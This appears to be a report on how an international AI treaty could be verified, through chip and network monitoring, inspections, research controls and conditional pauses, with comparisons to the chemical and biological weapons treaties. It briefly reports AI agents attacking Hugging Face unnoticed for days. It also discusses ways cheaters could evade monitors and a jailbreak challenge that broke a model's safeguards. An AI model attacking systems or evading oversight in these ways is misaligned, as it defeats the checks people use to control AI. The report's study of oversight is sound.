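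Taps also work only if they intercept all or almost all communication, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out. Even then, they might miss work that stayed inside the machines. Inspectors could deal with this by choosing numbers and making the operator fill the whole memory with them, which leaves no room for anything hidden. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates from tests on smaller machines that this would take 43 minutes for one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 servers. Including the disks could take more than 24 hours, which is too long for frequent checks.

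Some current chips can produce a signed statement of which program they are running. In principle, this would be the most precise method and would not need many inspectors. But it depends on trusting whoever designed and made the chip, and China and the United States have little reason to trust each other's chips on this. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. According to the workshop report, existing versions of this chip feature also cannot handle the largest models at a practical scale.

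A mathematical alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, lets an operator prove what computation it ran without revealing the data. These proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more computing than the computation being proved. Researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years, and proofs for frontier models may become practical in the next few years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, found no form of on-chip metering or cryptographic proof of training that was good enough to enforce a treaty.

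### Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

The logs and traffic that would expose a violation can reveal military as well as commercial secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that one cluster can serve customers, intelligence analysts and weapons programmes. An inspector who learned how many chips it had, how they were connected and when they were busy could work out how fast a rival might mobilise its computers in a war. A government that expects this will share less information, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access. Better analysis software improves both the checks and the spying.

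Cankaya's design is meant to break this cycle by keeping all confidential data inside the building. A smaller demonstration suggests that the principle works. According to Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed that parties could inspect the code for a check together before anyone ran it. A program can also erase everything except the answer, which a human inspector cannot do. But those three organizations were cooperating, and Daley thinks it is still a conjecture that anyone could separate the answer from the secrets when the other side is a hostile state.

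Military sites are the hardest to check. The draft treaty would let the agency adjust its checks according to how sensitive a cluster was for national security. Governments would probably insist on such a provision, but it would mean the lightest checks at the sites where they had the most to hide.

False alarms are a less dramatic risk but a more likely one. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one check in a million failed because of a faulty cable or a stray memory error, inspectors would see several apparent violations every day. The treaty would soon collapse if they treated each one as cheating, but dismissing them all would let a cheat pass off real violations as faults. Cankaya proposes a procedure, not yet written, that the two sides would agree on in advance. They would investigate an anomaly in steps, each revealing a little more, until they could tell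 whether it was an accident.

### Looking for undeclared sites

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* does not cover hidden computers, and most other technical work also concentrates on declared ones. For hidden ones, an authority would rely on older methods. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes a permanent network to monitor power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Scher and colleagues would add the work of police and intelligence agencies.

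These methods are good at finding large sites. OpenAI's chips drew about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, a secret site with 100,000 chips would draw about 110 megawatts, as much as nearly 90,000 homes, and satellite images could show its construction. A site with 1,000 chips would draw 1.1 megawatts, which is normal for a factory, but it could still be used to break the draft's ban in about a month. Sixteen chips use about as much power as 14 homes, too little to stand out in power records.

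If there was credible evidence against a site, the agency's Executive Council could order a challenge inspection by majority vote. The government concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors would come from lists agreed in advance, and both the accused government and the accuser would have to approve them. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

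Twenty-four hours seems about right for a small site, where a forbidden training run takes weeks. A site with 100,000 chips could finish one in seven hours and copy the model elsewhere before inspectors arrived, though such a site would be much harder to hide. The chips would be difficult to move in a day, but inspectors might not find proof of what the chips had been used for, so the treaty sensibly makes an undeclared cluster a violation in itself.

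The cap of 20 visits reflects politics rather than technical need. Daley recounts that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Neither figure was based on seismology. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Twenty visits would be ample if guided by good intelligence, but useless for searching a country at random. Governments would also have to be willing to request them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand challenge inspections since 1997, but none did so in the first 25 years.

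Training spread over many sites is the hardest case to check. Sixty clusters, each small enough to stay off the register, would together have nearly 1,000 chips. The chips would work more slowly over ordinary internet links than in one building, but methods for this kind of training keep improving. The draft treaty would forbid owners to link small clusters for such training and would restrict research on how to do it, but it offers no dependable way to detect violations of the ban on linking.

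Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips rather than buildings, because a chip tracked from the factory is accounted for wherever it goes. Their argument is persuasive for new chips but much less so for the millions already sold. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by studying only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their methods suit a treaty with a high limit better than one that starts at 16 chips.

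### People and research

A secret project also needs staff, any of whom might talk. The draft treaty would let them report anonymously to the agency, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented this, and oblige members to offer them and their families asylum. Punishing them would break the treaty. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower schemes as simple, well tested and ready to use. They cannot say how well the schemes would work, because this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

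David Luan, who then led Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model. If he is right, an agency could plausibly keep in touch with all of them, but a determined government could also vet them all for loyalty and move them somewhere remote.

Research is harder to check than training because developing a better algorithm may take little more than a good idea and a few chips. The draft's agency could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors permanently in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. These measures could reveal a large programme, especially if several employees gave different accounts of the same project, but they could hardly stop two colleagues from working something out on a whiteboard. They would also involve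 international officials monitoring scientists who had done nothing wrong. Better lie detectors would make the interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that they would be easy to abuse.

### How ready are these methods?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. They drew on 18 interviews with experts and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, though most of those answers have not been put into practice.

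| Layer | Usable now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Only if both sides trust the chipmaker | Openly tested designs that leading manufacturers adopt |
| Network taps | As prototypes | Proof that a cluster ran only the work its owner claimed |
| Power meters and other sensors | For rough estimates | Good predictions of the power each kind of work should use; tamper-proof housings |
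| Whistleblowers | Yes | Evidence that people would come forward against a state |
| Interviews | Yes | A reliable way to tell when someone is lying |
| National intelligence | Yes | A way for other countries to check its findings |

The three layers that are ready to use depend on people, and the three that might provide precise evidence need more engineering. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly thought that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

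*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford University's Martin School, was more hopeful. It found that even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could learn to check compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, provided they made a serious effort. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for such checks, which suggests that they thought existing efforts were too small.

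Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the most ambitious field test announced so far, an 18-month project on 16 H100s in a government-funded research institute. The project will check where the chips are, whether they run only declared jobs and which model they have loaded. An independent team at the institute will attack the system without showing Lucid its plans, and will publish the results even if they are bad. That is a much better test than a demonstration by the inventors. But OpenAI alone had about 100,000 times as many chips at the end of 2025. Lucid accepts that nobody has solved the problem of scale and that its system is not good enough for a treaty. It also cites Amodo Design's assessment that several necessary parts, including the security of the computers used for re-running work, are not on track.

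The authority would also have to keep updating its methods of checking. AMC Insights points out that chemical weapons inspectors still use largely the same procedures as in 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

A treaty signed now would have to use cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in a LessWrong post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. The draft treaty already requires owners to switch off chips if the agency cannot tell what they are doing. An idle data centre is easy to check because it uses little power and gives off little heat. But a shutdown would also stop every permitted use of those chips, and better verification tools would mainly let governments switch them back on.

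## How would it stop dangerous capabilities from being developed further, and for how long?

AI would keep improving even if inspectors could account for every chip. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names computation, algorithms and data as three sources of progress. A limit on the size of training runs restricts only computation, so it becomes less effective as researchers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

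Steady progress in algorithms gives regulators time to lower the limit on computation, but Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach outside today's machine learning might need so little computation that it would fall below any limit. Algorithms can probably still improve a lot, since people learn from far less data than AI models do.

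### Controlled and banned research

MIRI proposes regulating research as well as training. The draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research on better methods of building frontier models, training across many sites or on consumer hardware, better AI chips and ways to make them, and any approach to AI other than machine learning. The treaty's Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would class each line of work as "controlled" or "banned". Controlled research could continue if the scientists' government monitored it and let the division review it. The ban would extend to funding, hosting and teaching, because a company in one country could otherwise hire a programmer in a second to operate chips in a third.

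The narrower version that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 restricts only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify, and it explicitly permits work on applications such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling. This allows more research, but officials would have to judge how far an idea might advance AI, which even its inventor may not know. The earlier list is easier to apply but could restrict a student's dissertation on an obscure alternative to machine learning. Yet it exempts methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, so people could still legally look for ways to make existing models more capable.

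Besides enforcing these rules, each country's domestic agency would explain them to researchers in neighbouring fields and run a secure channel for people to report banned discoveries they made by accident. In the November version, American and Chinese officials would interview the researchers, whose own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. The two countries would also supply the auditors for high-risk organisations. This version would monitor researchers' employment but, unlike the earlier draft, not their whereabouts.

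*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could support such rules. For known organisations, Scher favours software that reads all of a company's code and reports only signs of banned work, which would keep human inspectors away from trade secrets. For secret projects, the best methods are still whistleblowers and spies.

The main difficulty is that developers may need very little hardware to produce a new idea. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Under MIRI's drafts, monitoring would begin at twice that many chips, and developers would have to report a run at ten times that much computation.

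A secret discovery would be harder to use than to make. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually need a big cluster to test them. If inspectors reviewed the code for every run on the monitored clusters, they could look for unpublished methods. The discovery would then be useful only to someone who also had a large secret data centre.

Scher guesses that criminalising this research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, advances that now take a year would take between ten and a hundred years. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the people who carried on might be the most capable or the best funded.

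### The arguments over research bans

Supporters point out that governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. Scientists have also limited their own research. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

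Secrecy may have delayed the Soviet atomic bomb, but it did not prevent it. After American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed their silence and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. Encryption is probably a closer comparison to AI, since it too consists of ideas that anyone with a computer can use. The United States controlled the export of strong encryption as a weapon until 1996, yet a free program that an American released in 1991 soon spread abroad. Unlike encryption, the most capable AI models still take enormous computing clusters to train, which helps a regulator.

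The small number of experts is a better reason to think an agency could stop dangerous capabilities from being developed further. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The IAEA made more than 3,000 checks in 2024, so an agency could interview 5,000 people a year. It could also offer them other work. From 1994 an international centre helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, partly so they would not sell their skills. But the number of people to cover grows quickly as the definition of an expert widens. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

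Critics object first to the loss of free inquiry. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and Scher warns that governments could use the same measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. It is unclear whether American law would allow a ban on publishing. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the secrecy law. A ban on teaching and publishing AI methods would raise the same constitutional question for a much larger field.

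Research that makes AI safer is also hard to separate from research that makes it more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which also made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Under either draft, officials could class a similar invention as a better training method and ban it. That would defeat the purpose of the halt, which is supposed to last until researchers have learned to align AI. Officials could instead allow such work under the controlled category, but they would have to decide case by case, often before anyone knew what a method could do.

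A ban also can't undo what has already been published. Nuclear secrecy began when only a few laboratories understood fission, whereas thousands of papers and downloadable models already show how to build capable AI. Barnett notes that companies are still publishing on how to train models across scattered sites, one of the topics MIRI would restrict. Scher thinks outsiders might be several months behind if companies kept their newest methods secret. A research ban could therefore slow further progress, and would work best against large organisations with something to lose, but it would not prevent a small group from building on what is already public.

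### When AI does the research

The case for watching a few thousand experts depends on people doing the research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. By June 2026 Scher thought people still mattered to the research, but expected AI to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty took effect. Barnett reports that AI companies are racing to automate their own research. Nobody knows when they will succeed, but in 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2033.

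Today a secret project needs both experts and chips. Once AI can replace the experts, the project will need only chips, and running a model takes far fewer of them than training one. Interviews, auditors and offers of asylum would then achieve much less, because the project might involve hardly any people. Inspectors could read everything an automated researcher writes with fewer legal and moral objections than if the researcher were a person, but only on chips they know about.

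One remedy is to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Scher suggests limiting computer code to perhaps 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. The rule would also do nothing about models that already write code well. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so a copy fits on a portable drive.

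The alternative is to control what people do with such models, either by screening every request for signs of AI research or by allowing chips to run only approved models. Companies already screen for other forbidden uses, but users can disguise their requests. The nearest precedent for locking chips to approved software is the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. These weaknesses are the strongest practical argument for acting early, because a ban on research would be much easier to enforce before AI could do the work.

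### A treaty with a trigger

Governments that would not accept a halt now might agree in advance to stop if AI became too dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed such a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *TIME* magazine in 2024. The treaty's members, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Most development could continue until then, so governments would give up much less by signing this treaty than by signing MIRI's.

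Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain how it would work:

1. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, set a threshold of training computation.
2. Developers above the threshold submit to audits of their models, security and management. The institutes test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings.
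3. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, the government concerned must make sure that development pauses.

The rules would apply to military as well as civilian models, and an international laboratory like MAGIC would get no exemption.

The institutes are independent of the companies but not of their governments, which may want to win the race. They might also be unable to examine models from each other's countries closely, because the most revealing tests require secret access and security clearance. An American institute and a Chinese one would probably each judge their own country's models, and each government would have to trust the other's verdict. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, but five bodies together did similar work.

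The test is just as uncertain. In *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, the text of the *TIME* article, the Observatory suggested that a developer might have to show that the risk of losing control was below 0.002% (one in 50,000) a year, a threshold it took from nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can estimate such small risks by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI model. Without them, a regulator would need about 150,000 years of combined operation with no loss of control to be 95% confident that the risk was that low.

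The 2025 paper drops this number and leaves the decision to the institutes, but it is unclear about who bears the burden of proof. It first says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which leaves the developer to show that the model is safe enough. It then says development should pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which means they must prove the danger. This difference would decide most cases, since the evidence will usually be inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues accept that testing is still immature, and they quote Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

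The researcher Luca Righetti would have governments first agree on a test result alarming enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial in which a model clearly helped amateurs to do something dangerous. Scientists would then build that trial. This would make the trigger for a pause harder to dispute but also slower, because a trial takes time and can't begin until the model exists.

The signal might not arrive in time. One reader of the *TIME* article objected that the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". Barnett argues more carefully that governments may learn where the point of no return was only after passing it, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous development by itself. By then the dangerous model would exist, and its owner could not prove that every copy was gone.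 The Observatory itself warned that another breakthrough like the transformer might lead to human-level AI within a few months of training. Developers may also be slow to notice what their models are doing, as in summer 2026, when OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

A trigger would be more useful if governments prepared everything else beforehand. MIRI's draft allows 120 days just to find and register existing chips, so a treaty that began this work only after an alarm would lose four months. If the chip register, inspectors and legal powers were already in place, a pause could begin within days. Preparing early would make the trigger much more credible, but it would remove part of the appeal of waiting, because members would have to accept intrusive inspections before anyone had agreed there was an emergency.

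### How long could a halt last?

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models why it might fail much sooner. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the level at which AI development was frozen more quickly, so its rival has less time to respond and needs closer monitoring. The pause becomes unsustainable when the monitoring costs more than either country gains by cooperating.

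In Gan's worked example, that happens after 18.9 months. If both countries do matching safety research and can verify it, the pause lasts 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest that a long halt would also have to restrict the chip supply. The November draft would let its Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year.

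### What would justify lifting the limits?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders could add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

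Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses four criteria to rate how well such conditions would work in a treaty. Finke puts accuracy first, meaning whether the condition tracks the real risk even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper. The others, in order, are national freedom (how much freedom the condition leaves governments), verifiability (whether everyone can tell that it has been met) and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully).

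| Condition for relaxing or leaving the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits have no stated end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
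| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| The world is better prepared for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members agree on the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only better preparation scores high on accuracy, but it is the hardest to define. Members could ask a council of experts to judge it, but governments might disagree with the council. Members could instead require a model that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes one system that nobody broke on all ten test questions in about 3,000 hours of paid attacks. Several people then did so within five days of a public challenge. If members had accepted the first result, they would have lifted the treaty's limits even though the system could still be broken.

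A lack of incidents is easier to check, but it is little evidence that more capable models would be safe, because the treaty could be keeping current models too weak to cause harm. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also stage an incident. The existence of a global project would not show that its staff knew how to build AI safely.

Finke therefore recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for lifting the limits and members would try to agree on them. If they failed, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The ozone treaties are a partial precedent. Governments agreed to study the problem in the Vienna Convention of 1985, and two years later they set binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. An AI treaty would instead apply limits from the start and leave the conditions for lifting them until later.

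This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but if the extension needs everyone's agreement, a country that wants to resume the race can block it, along with every proposed condition, and wait for the treaty to expire. Companies could also spend the last year preparing to restart. MIRI's agreement has no end date, and the council that could relax it decides by consensus, so a single member could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed. Someone who fears extinction will prefer limits that continue by default, while someone who mainly fears losing the benefits of AI will want them to expire.

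### Duration and withdrawal in arms control

None of the eight agreements and treaty systems that Finke surveyed names an achievement that would bring it to an end. They set a term or run indefinitely, and most of the space they give to endings concerns members who want to leave early. The arms-control treaties with the most eventful endings show how much the terms vary:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
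|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a member ended it | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years; members made it permanent in 1995 | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
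| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus an extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty has since expired |

(Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

For an AI treaty, Finke recommends a withdrawal notice period of four months, about the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. A country outside the treaty might suddenly start building one, and members would want to be free to respond before it caught up. If no outsider could do this, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

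Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give twelve months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to the council's control or make them permanently unusable. A country that left with its data centres intact could start a forbidden training run the next day. But a government that was leaving in order to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to surrender the machines it needed. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options that their draft does not adopt. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, or both countries could keep important data centres in third countries that could seize them if either left.

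## Why might biological and chemical weapons need to be covered?

Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons in nearly every country, so an AI authority would need a good reason to cover them too. The usual argument is that the treaties have gaps and that AI makes those gaps more dangerous. Decades of violations show the gaps clearly, but AI's effect is harder to measure. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI made little difference to whether beginners succeeded.

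### What the chemical weapons inspectors do

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members, which may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. The OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, checks that they comply, with a staff of about 500. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), an annex to the treaty sorts the most important chemicals into three schedules:

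- **Schedule 1** lists weapons such as sarin, which have little or no peaceful use.
- **Schedule 2** lists chemicals that could go into a weapon but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large quantities.
- **Schedule 3** lists chemicals that could go into a weapon but that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics.

Governments declare the sites that handle these chemicals, along with other plants that might be able to make them, and inspectors visit some of these sites each year. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries and 3,518 inspections of weapons and former weapons factories.

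Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of it. The last item, a rocket filled with sarin, was destroyed at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Members of the convention also destroyed 74 weapons factories and converted another 23 to peaceful work. The work suited inspectors because they could weigh the stockpiles, and most of the owners wanted to get rid of their ageing weapons anyway.

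An OPCW member accused of cheating cannot refuse a challenge inspection, which only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop. This is stronger than the rule in MIRI's draft treaty on AI, which requires a majority vote in favour of an inspection, but no OPCW member had ever requested a challenge inspection by October 2025. A government that requested one might expose its intelligence sources, and if the inspectors arrived too late and found nothing, the accused would look innocent.

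### Weapons that nobody declared

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Skripal survived, but a local woman who came across the discarded poison died. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it.

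Novichok agents were not on any schedule at the time. Using one as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But the schedules determine what factories must declare and what inspectors routinely look for. Members added the Novichok family in 2019, decades after Soviet chemists invented it.

In 2020 someone used a similar agent on Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. The Trench's *OPCW* records that 55 members issued a joint statement about the poisoning at their conference the following year. None demanded a challenge inspection. Britain was still responding with its own measures in July 2026, when it sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) links them to the Salisbury attack and to a chemical believed to have killed Navalny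 in 2024.

Syria cheated on a larger scale. It joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of declared agents. In January 2016 inspectors confirmed that all of it had been destroyed. But they could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and they went on to document many more chemical attacks, several of them by Syrian government forces.

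After the Assad government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let the inspectors in. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, reported in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that they had since visited 19 sites, 15 of which Syria had never declared. They had also gathered enough evidence to conclude that Syria should have declared at least two more locations. The team responsible for identifying who carried out the chemical attacks had existed since 2018 but had never before been allowed into the country. The inspectors had been right for a decade that Syria was hiding something, but they could prove it only after the government changed.

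Arias described two other limits on the inspectors. They cannot open an investigation unless a member asks, so they could only monitor reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war. Governments also don't have to accept regular inspections of their riot-control agents, such as tear gas, which are legal for police but illegal in war. Laboratories three times found one of these agents in samples from the front line in Ukraine, but the OPCW cannot check how either army uses its stocks.

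Money is now the OPCW's most urgent problem. Its 2026 budget was about €83 million, including €33 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a quarter of the annual budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the agency may have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has also halted its own funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An AI authority that relied on dues scaled to national wealth would be just as exposed to a shortfall if its largest contributor lost interest.

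### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapon. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists 189 members as of September 2025. No international organisation enforces the convention. The support unit has four staff in a UN office in Geneva, who organise meetings and collect paperwork. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

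Every April, members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report on their laboratories, defence research, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks. As of September 2025, the most members that had reported in any one year was 113. Nobody is responsible for checking the reports. A member that suspects a violation can ask the Security Council to investigate, but a permanent member can veto the request. Russia made the first such request in 2022, accusing the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and only China voted with it.

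The worst known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention began almost at once. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official texts, yet in the early 1970s it set up a secret network of institutes and factories to develop biological weapons, which by some estimates employed as many as 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Other governments argued about the cause until President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, and no inspector had a right to visit the plant during those thirteen years.

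The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea have biological weapons programmes, but it has published little of its evidence. CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, points out that over the past half-century biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared. It gives the convention much of the credit. Part of the reason may also be that germs are unreliable weapons for an army, since they can infect its own soldiers.

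### How the talks on inspection collapsed

By the early 1990s, Iraq and the Soviet Union had shown that a government could sign the Biological Weapons Convention and ignore it. In 1995 members began to negotiate a protocol to create an inspectorate. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted occasional visits, and opened suspicious sites to investigators. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

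The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the visits would be too weak to catch cheating but intrusive enough to expose military research and drug companies' trade secrets. They said no redrafting would fix the approach. Other governments also had complaints, especially about export controls, but most were willing to continue. They chose not to create an inspectorate without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. In December the Americans proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year.

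Both American objections had some merit, but addressing one would have worsened the other, because a stronger inspectorate would have exposed more secrets. Inspectors of AI data centres would face the same trade-off. Sealed computers might resolve it there, but biology has no equivalent yet.

In 2022, after 21 years without returning to verification, members set up a working group to consider it along with other ways to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 delegates had agreed or nearly agreed 93.5% of the text, with five working days of talks remaining. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a deal. Russia has already used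 procedural objections to prevent substantive annual meetings (CBW Events, 2025).

The final session opened on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, and that AI and biotechnology were making the means of developing these weapons easier to get. Even a successful session would not give the treaty a way to verify compliance, because the draft text on verification mostly lists possible subjects for later discussions.

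### Why biology is harder to inspect than chemistry

A chemical weapons programme needs large quantities of chemicals, and an inspector can compare what a factory bought with what it sold. Living agents multiply, so this accounting doesn't work for biological weapons. A government could destroy its stock in front of witnesses but keep one hidden vial and regrow the rest later. No germ has an equivalent of the IAEA's benchmark for the amount of uranium needed to make one bomb.

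The equipment is also small and ordinary. Around 2000, an American defence agency had a team build a miniature germ plant in Nevada to test how easily such a site could be spotted. The team built it from commercial equipment, and the purchases attracted no attention.

Above all, an observer cannot tell at once whether a laboratory's work is legal, because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, says that for this reason some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible. Trump's speech promised an AI-based verification system, but few of those specialists expect it to solve the problem alone. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that biotechnology is spread throughout the economy, from farming to medicine. The treaty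 also allows members to keep dangerous germs for peaceful and defensive research, so finding anthrax in a military laboratory would not by itself prove a violation. Inspectors would have to judge intentions, which Lilienthal's consultants wanted to avoid in 1946.

In Iraq, determined inspectors exposed a biological weapons programme despite these difficulties. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had the power to go where they liked. Iraq told them that its largest biological weapons plant made animal feed. The inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported far more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. This took four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and was under sanctions. But the key evidence came from purchase records rather than laboratory samples, so an inspectorate could find evidence of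 a weapons programme even if it could never certify that a country had no weapons.

### Does AI help beginners?

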